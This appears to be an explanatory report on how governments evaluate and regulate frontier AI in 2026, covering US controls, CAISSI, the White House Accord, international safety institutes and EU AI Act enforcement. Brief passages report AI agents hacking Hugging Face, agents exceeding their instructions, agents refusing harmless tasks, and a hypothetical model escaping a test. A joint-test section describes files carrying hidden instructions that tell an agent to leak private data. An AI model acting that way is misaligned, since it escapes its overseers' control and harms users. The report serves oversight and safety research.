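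*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens and that Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, with extra safeguards, earlier that week.

Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that its section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing. Lutnick's controls "effectively" created a licensing regime anyway, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The order did not limit the government's other legal powers, so both decisions could be lawful. But companies could no longer assume that federal oversight would be voluntary.

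#### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the letter, but several other officials were involved. Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, shared Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough.

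The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. The centre's director, Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and then held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials. Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

This conclusion is plausible but hard to check, because it relies largely on unnamed sources and the centre has not published its results. If the tests showed that Mythos was dangerous, Lutnick may have agreed with the results, even if other officials persuaded him to act. If they showed that the safeguards worked, he overruled his own department's experts. The centre already belonged to the department that imposed the controls, so moving it to another department would not necessarily have given it more say.

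Transformer also describes the centre as only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported problems privately, however, which weakens this evidence.

### From Fall's resignation to the White House

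On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. A department official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also became acting director of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

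In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on some AI systems. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

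Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, argued for leaving such decisions to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Supporters of the arrangement say that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The events of June support the argument for closeness, since people with access to Trump decided what happened to Anthropic's models. Britain made a similar choice when it moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, but it announced the move publicly, and ministers answer to Parliament for AISI's work. An informal arrangement leaves it unclear who can edit a report and whom Congress should question if one disappears.

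Being close to the White House would therefore help the centre most if officials there wanted technical advice and let it publish at least a summary of its findings. It would make the problem worse if they mainly wanted to control what the public learned. Whether the centre starts reporting on American models again will show more about its independence than its place in the government does.

### The White House Accord

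On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, did not sign.

The companies promised four layers of protection for frontier models: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord is voluntary, although its supporters call it "morally binding", and it leaves room for later federal legislation. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

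In October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
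| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much power the team will have to delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, since there is no deadline |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | When all the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether the companies' standards will be comparable |
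| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members, who will check whether the company is keeping its promises | What happens if they find a breach |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents did this when they hacked Hugging Face in July, so the accord deals with a real problem. It also covers behaviour that the June order's tests of cyber capability could miss. But the promise to form a safety team may change little at companies that already have one.

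#### Who would check the auditors?

Each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who is too strict could lose a customer. In a Fortune article, *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, asked who would audit the auditors (Desai, 2026). Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from a rule requiring them, but the question is still a good one. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance, and CAISSI had no role in the December deadlines.

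One proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would give the centre influence but not the power to block a model. The centre would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee the organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor, but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The centre would need more staff, which is one reason to consider the $100 million budget and the new duties together.

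The accord is far from ordinary regulation. In car safety, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Under the accord, AI companies choose their own auditors and adopt internal standards, and they have not promised to publish the audits.

### The cryptography findings

In December 2026 the government responded quickly to a different kind of finding, from the companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

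The government had already begun to act. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The next day, the Super Intelligence Force discussed the findings at its meeting with the accord's signatories. The White House said afterwards that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

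The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both also moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

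This finding was easier to act on than the tests of Mythos. Experts can check a mathematical weakness directly, but after a simulated attack they can still disagree about what the model could do to a well-defended network. Replacement standards already existed, so officials did not have to invent a remedy or decide whether to restrict a product. The companies also took their results directly to the government, where the NSA's cryptographers could assess them.

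The public dates do not show how long officials had known about the weaknesses, so the full response may have taken longer than it appears. The response also depended on Anthropic and OpenAI choosing to tell the government what they had found. Neither the June order nor the accord legally requires companies to report such discoveries.

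## Which other governments run such research, and how are findings pooled?

Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, India, France and Australia have set up AI safety institutes, and China has a looser association of research bodies. None started with the power to block a model. Most of these governments pool their work through an international network, which mainly develops better ways to test models. Two groups of experts also summarise the evidence for governments, but it is hard to show that either has led to a law or a restriction.

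### The national institutes

The table describes each body as its government first set it up or announced it, so budgets and hosts may have changed since. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Country | Start | Host | Initial funding | Main way of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | The federal innovation department | C$50 million over five years | Funds academic research and runs projects with the National Research Council |
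| Japan | February 2024 | The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body | – | Coordinates several ministries and writes guidance on testing |
| Singapore | May 2024 | The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre, from 2022 | Does its own research and testing |
| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | – | Does its own research and testing |
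| India | January 2025 | The IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | – | Coordinates projects at universities and other institutions |
| France | January 2025 | The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | – | Coordinates four existing public bodies |
| Australia | Announced in November 2025 | The industry department | A$29.9 million | Tests models and advises regulators |
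| China | February 2025 | An association of universities, laboratories and state-backed institutes | – | Coordinates its members and represents them abroad |

Where figures exist, these institutes have much less money than Britain's AISI. Canada's initial budget works out at roughly £5 million a year, less than a tenth of the £60 million AISI had before its October 2026 increase. Staff numbers are harder to compare because several institutes borrow people from other bodies. South Korea planned for about 30 staff, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff alone.

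A government can set up a coordinating body quickly and cheaply. France's institute, INESIA, brought together organisations such as the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria without creating a new legal entity. Its researchers already had jobs and laboratories, but they work for organisations with other priorities. Australia also relied on existing expertise before it announced an institute. For an international test in February 2025, it used researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

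South Korea's institute has a firmer legal basis than AISI or the American testing centre, because the country's AI Basic Act provides for it. But the science ministry holds the power to investigate companies. The institute can give the ministry evidence, and the ministry decides whether to act.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China do not belong. The members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

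The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes did. Its work changed less than its name, because its members were already concentrating on how to test models.

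The members have different reasons for taking part. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, described the network's mission as building trust in AI. The American centre wants to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The members may find it easiest to agree on measurement, because even a government that opposes regulation can use a reliable test.

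In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions about automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. Its first full guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to:

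- decide what they want to measure before choosing a test;
- check whether the model may have seen the questions during training;
- try different prompts and settings, since a model may be able to do more than it does by default;
- compare automated grades with human grades on a sample of answers.

The guidance does not cover tests of AI agents, of safeguards, of a model's tendency to misbehave, or of how much a model helps someone attempting a harmful task. Regulators worried about serious harm need these tests most. AISI's simulated network attack, for example, tested agents, and its study of virus instructions measured how much a model helps. The members started with an easier subject, which new evaluators are likely to need first, and plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

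UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice that some institutes have also published themselves. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole AI system, such as a customer service tool, and not just the model inside it. Canada's wants evaluators to share as much as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. INESIA advises evaluators with little money to first ask who will use the result and which findings would change that person's decision. This is good advice for any institute that wants to influence regulation, because even a technically impressive test is of little use to an official if every result would lead to the same decision.

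### What a joint test of AI agents found

The network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, then a larger one on AI agents, whose results it published in July 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the part on cyberattacks. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also took part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States, which hosted the network's launch, among the participants.

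Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the fraud and leaks part worked:

1. The researchers collected tasks from public tests and turned many of the questions into instructions. "How can I do this" became "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks.
2. Participants translated the tasks, and the software tools that the agents would use, from English into eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Each language had 156 tasks.
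3. Singapore ran two models as agents. The tools were simulations, so an agent that tried to transfer stolen money did not actually move any.
4. People fluent in each language marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Two other models graded the same attempts, so that the researchers could compare their grades with the human ones.

Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless but involved a file or web page with a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third group was ambiguous or risky in a way the user might not have noticed, such as a request to post a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

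The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller model averaged 23%, from 14% to 35%. In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversations, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The models and tasks differed, so the gap is only a rough indication that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

An agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by being unable to use its tools properly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore combines dangerous behavior with incompetence, and a regulator would need to separate them. An agent that now bungles harmful tasks may become more dangerous as it improves, because it will be able to finish them.

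The sample was also too small to rank most of the languages. If *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error for a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks is about 8 percentage points in either direction. The true uncertainty is larger, because Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once and some translation errors made the tools fail. Agents appeared slightly safer in English overall, but only one of the two models showed this difference.

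The comparison of graders is more useful to regulators. The two models' grades differed from the human annotators' on about 23% and 28% of attempts, and were more lenient in most languages. In one case, an agent was asked to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the grading models classed the request as harmless. Automated grading is much cheaper than paying people to read every attempt, but if the human grades were right, a regulator that relied on it would have misjudged about a quarter of these attempts.

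The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the AI Office, Britain and Australia as the three members that ran the cyber tests. They limited two openly available models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI cautioned that this might not be true of more capable models, and in July 2026 it warned that tests that use little compute could understate cyber risk. A regulator that had made the 2025 limit a fixed rule might therefore have underestimated the next generation of models.

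The network did not name any of the models because it was studying test methods, not ranking products, so no regulator could have used the results to act against a particular company. The exercise helps regulation indirectly, since a regulator that later tests a named model can avoid some of the mistakes.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI. The British government commissions the resulting International AI Safety Report and provides much of its staff support. The 2026 edition, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, lists nine secretariat members from AISI and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

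More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio's leadership. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to the international advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to civil society organisations and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had final responsibility. Governments could therefore influence the text through the experts they nominated but could not veto it. China, India and the EU nominated experts, but the published list of nominating countries does not include the United States.

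The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. AI was changing too quickly for an annual report, so the team also published two shorter "Key Updates" that year. The first, in October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025). The next full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

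The main conclusions of the 2026 edition include:

- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, the limit was under 10 minutes.
- Criminals and groups associated with governments were using AI in cyberattacks, but it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.
- Existing systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.
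- AI had not affected overall employment, but demand for early-career workers was falling in some occupations, such as writing.
- Safeguards had improved, but users could still sometimes get round them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Several layers of protection worked better than one.

Parts of the report soon looked dated. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack in some attempts. This is consistent with the half-hour figure, because the model was not reliable at the longer task. But a minister who had read only the report could easily have underestimated what the best models could sometimes do.

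Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced models. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. They judged that scientific uncertainty was greatest for these models and that a careful summary would be most useful there.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations because its purpose is to give governments a shared account of the evidence. There is probably also a diplomatic reason, since the advisory panel includes nominees from countries with very different approaches to regulation, who can agree that safeguards have weaknesses without agreeing on whether to license AI companies. The drawback is that ministers can praise the report without committing to anything. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw drew attention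 to thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a specific safeguard if a model reaches a given level. He did not say that India would require either.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. It is separate from the EU's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office. The UN panel's 40 members must publish an annual assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They can also publish short briefs on urgent subjects and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Like Bengio's writing team, they do not recommend policies.

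The UN chose the panel's members through an open call, which attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. The secretary-general, António Guterres, then proposed 40 for the General Assembly to appoint. The *Open Call for Candidates* allowed at most two panel members of any one nationality or organisation, so the United States and China have two each, although their companies develop almost all the leading models.

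The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but it put the appointments to a vote in February 2026. They passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. The two American members can still take part because all members serve in a personal capacity. But the American vote makes the United States, which has the most leading AI companies, less likely to act on the panel's advice.

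The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI capabilities were improving faster than methods for managing the risks. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes had not. It also paid more attention than Bengio's team to inequality between countries. By one estimate, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. Most countries lacked the expertise to assess frontier models themselves, and the panel called the institutions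 that could provide independent assessments "embryonic".

Most governments could not afford to copy AISI, which is a good argument for pooling research. But a summary of published studies does not give them access to unreleased models, so they still depend on companies, or on the few governments with testing agreements, for new evidence.

The panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that is open to every member state and cannot make binding rules. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, which gave delegates only five days to read the preliminary report. On its release, the full text was available in English and French, and only the summary in all six official UN languages. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in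 May 2027.

The panel is more independent of governments in what it writes than in how it is funded. UN officials do not review or approve its findings, but they coordinate its secretariat, and the panel relies on outside donors. It thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without which it "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities".

The two assessments also overlap. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the UN panel. The panel cites the first Key Update and also writes of an "evidence dilemma". Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two entirely separate groups. The overlap does help them divide the work, and the UN panel includes many people from countries with little frontier research of their own.

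### Comparison with the climate panel

The usual model for international scientific advice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. Its volunteer authors review published research, and governments approve the main summary line by line.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About seven and a half years for the last full set of reports, finished in March 2023 | About a year between editions, with updates in between | Four months from first meeting to preliminary report, then annual |
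| Government approval of the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary for policymakers | None, although governments nominate expert reviewers | None, although the General Assembly appoints the members |
| Link to negotiations | Regular climate conferences under a binding treaty | Informs discussion at AI summits | Presents its report to a forum that cannot make binding rules |

The IPCC's schedule would be far too slow for AI, and even annual reports may be too slow. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it almost triples in the 12 months between the two editions of the Safety Report (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). If it doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's faster estimate, it grows almost sixfold.

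Line-by-line approval is slow and can lead to cautious wording, because any government can object to a sentence. But a government that has approved a statement about climate science cannot easily reject it in the next negotiation. Neither AI assessment requires this approval, so its writers can publish uncomfortable conclusions quickly, but governments can easily ignore them.

As a compromise, scientists could publish urgent findings without approval, and governments could meet once a year to endorse a short statement of what they accept. The statement would always be somewhat out of date, but it would give negotiators an agreed starting point. The United States would probably be difficult to persuade to sign, since it voted against the panel's members.

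The IPCC's influence also depends on the treaties and targets governments have adopted. Its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992, under which countries negotiate every year. In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments had requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement. That same month, the British government asked its official climate advisers to review the country's existing legal emissions target, and Parliament adopted a net zero target in June 2019. Most governments have no comparable target for AI, so nobody automatically has to make a decision when a new finding is published.

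### What governments have done because of the reports

There is no well-documented case of a government adopting a law or restricting a model because of either AI assessment. Officials have used the assessments as background for meetings, which may shape later decisions in ways outsiders cannot see.

In September 2026, twenty countries and the EU asked the UN for an AI watchdog that could verify compliance with rules, the most ambitious proposal since the UN panel's report. *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reports that the United States and China did not join them, and that OpenAI promoted a rival set of rules led by the United States. Less than three months before the request, the panel had warned that safeguards could not keep up with AI. The panel may have strengthened the case for a watchdog, but the timing alone does not show that it did. Governments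 also had reason to act because of that summer's incidents, such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is a similar case. It calls for independent experts to check how companies manage risk, which would help fill the gap in independent assessment that the UN panel identified. But when Andy Burnham announced the compact on 30 November 2026, he quoted the letter AISI's directors had written the day before, while the international assessments dated from February and July.

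National institutes may remain the main source of urgent warnings, even if the international assessments become more influential. The assessments are most useful to governments that have no institute of their own, and those governments rarely have control over the companies that build frontier models.

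## How can a finding change what the EU requires?

The European Union can act on new evidence about an AI model without passing a new law, because the AI Act already lets the European Commission put a model under stricter rules, demand documents about it, test it and tell its developer to take it off the market. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do. By early November 2026 there was no public sign that the panel had sent an alert or that the Commission had restricted a model.

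### What developers have to do

The Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market a "provider". All providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a model has systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four more duties. The provider must:

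- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, and deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from the model's development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The phrase "state of the art" lets research change a company's duties without changing the wording of the law. If researchers show that a common test misses much of what a model can do, a provider that keeps relying on that test may no longer comply. But a company can dispute what the state of the art is.

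The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

### Which models the stricter rules cover

The Commission publishes the current text of the Act online, article by article. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is

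operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers that a model learns during training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it would need about 1.08 × 10^25 and would be over it.

Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks, but it has to support this with evidence, and the Commission decides.

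The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. It has to consider criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. If evaluations showed that a cheaply trained model was as capable as much larger ones, the Commission could use the results to bring that model under the stricter rules. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

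Computing power is only a rough indicator of danger, so the Commission can change the threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act. This is a rule that a law empowers the Commission to adopt itself. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. A delegated act is much quicker than amending the law but too slow for an emergency. It also changes the rules for every provider, so designation is better when the evidence concerns a single model.

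### Revising the Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how providers can meet their duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed. A provider that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

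The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and can propose a streamlined process for updates. The Office can also issue guidance in response to new technology or a change in the risks. The Code came out in July 2025, so the first review is due by summer 2027.

Revising the Code is probably the easiest way to turn a research finding into general practice. For example, if evaluators agreed that tests of AI agents needed a much larger computing budget, the AI Office could propose adding this to the Code. Companies might refuse to sign a stricter version, but they would then have to persuade the Commission that their own methods were good enough. The Code is temporary. Once the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the Commission has requested), providers that follow it will be legally presumed to comply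 with the duties it covers.

### Incident reports

A report of a serious incident gives the AI Office evidence from outside testing. The office can respond by asking for more documents or evaluating the model, and several similar reports could justify changing the Code.

It is less clear how far the duty to report covers accidents with unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and providers may have to notify the Commission before they finish training a model. A company and the AI Office could therefore disagree about whether the company had to report an unreleased model's escape from a test. This matters because recursive self-improvement would also happen mainly inside companies.

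The AI Office gets information from companies' own reports, but it has also set up a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and a channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. Both groups may know about a problem long before an outside researcher could find it.

### Documents, tests and restrictions

Three articles of the Act set out what the Commission can do about a particular model:

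| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and other information | To check compliance, or when the Scientific Panel makes a justified request |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | When the documents are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Tell the provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When this is necessary and appropriate. To demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |

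The Commission can fine a provider that refuses these requests. The AI Office can start with a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding on the company and close the case.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators testing a model to ask for the same access as the provider's own employees, including to the model's weights (its learned parameters). The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging so that the company cannot watch how officials test its model. Britain's AISI has no such rights and depends on the companies' consent.

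In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs to find both a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. Overlooking a serious danger might well be a breach, since providers have a duty to assess risks. A company might challenge the Commission's power to order these measures in court, because that power appears in the Commission's procedural rules and not in Article 93 of the Act.

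Fines take longer. Before imposing one, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but steps in the investigation restart that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time in court.

The AI Office calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice", and the European Commission says it may use these formal powers if discussions are not sufficient. The Office had already been holding such discussions for a year when the powers took effect. The discussions can produce quick improvements, but outsiders cannot easily tell which finding led to which change.

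### How a qualified alert works

Only the Scientific Panel can issue a qualified alert. A university, company or member of the public with worrying evidence can send it to a panel member, but cannot start the procedure. The European Commission's *Article 90* sets out the grounds for an alert and its contents, and the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the voting rules and deadlines.

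1. Suspicion. The panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. It does not need proof.
2. Drafting. Panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative. It must include a point of contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. If at least three members ask, the chair can have a hearing organised to gather evidence.
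3. The vote. A simple majority of all members must support the alert, which means 31 if the panel has its full 60 members.
4. The AI Office's decision. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert. It can ask for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it.
5. Action or closure. The AI Office can use any of the powers in Articles 91 to 93, after informing the AI Board, where the member states are represented. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
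6. Advice. If the AI Office goes ahead, a rapporteur (lead expert) and two other contributors advise the Commission on the measures.

The panel may lack information that only the company has. A rapporteur working on one of the panel's tasks can ask the AI Office to obtain it if at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60) support the request. The AI Office has two weeks to consider the request and can refuse it to protect trade secrets or because it considers it unnecessary. The panel can still issue an alert based on public evidence.

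The AI Office must by law decide how to respond to the alert, but it does not have to restrict the model. This route is still stronger than most in other countries. In Britain, for example, a minister can ignore a finding from AISI.

### A hypothetical case

The company, the finding and the votes in this example are invented. Larkfield sells a model that the Commission has already classified as having systemic risk. University researchers discover that agents using the model can break into control software at European water companies.

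| Date in 2027 | What happens | Legal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The researchers send their results to a panel member, who starts drafting an alert | None |
| 25 January | 31 members vote for the alert, and the panel sends it to the AI Office | The AI Office has until 8 February |
| 3 February | The AI Office asks for the researchers' test logs | The alert is now incomplete |
| 12 February | The panel supplies the logs | The AI Office has until 26 February |
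| 26 February | The AI Office informs the AI Board and decides to pursue an evaluation | Met |
| 5 March | After consulting the Board, the Commission requests access to the model by 19 March | The Commission chooses the deadline |
| 19 March to 30 April | Two panel members test the model for the Commission and confirm the danger | None |
| 14 May | Larkfield offers to block the attacks and monitor its customers' agents | None |
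| 31 May | The Commission makes Larkfield's commitments binding | None |

The procedure takes 18 weeks from the vote to the binding commitments, and the AI Office's initial decision takes less than five of them. Most of the rest is spent getting access, testing and negotiating, for which the Act sets no fixed time limit. If the time horizon for cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about 1.8-fold during those 18 weeks.

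The Commission could act sooner if Larkfield appeared to have broken the Act, for instance by never assessing the risk of such attacks. It could then order Larkfield to stop offering the model while the tests continued. If Larkfield offered nothing useful in May, the Commission could tell it to restrict or withdraw the model.

The case would take longer if Larkfield's model were not yet classified as having systemic risk. Article 92 allows the AI Office to investigate systemic risks only in models that already have that status, so the Commission would probably have to designate the model first. Meanwhile, it could check whether Larkfield was following the rules for ordinary general-purpose models.

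### The Scientific Panel

The Commission opened applications for the panel in June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). It appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), only two months before enforcement began.

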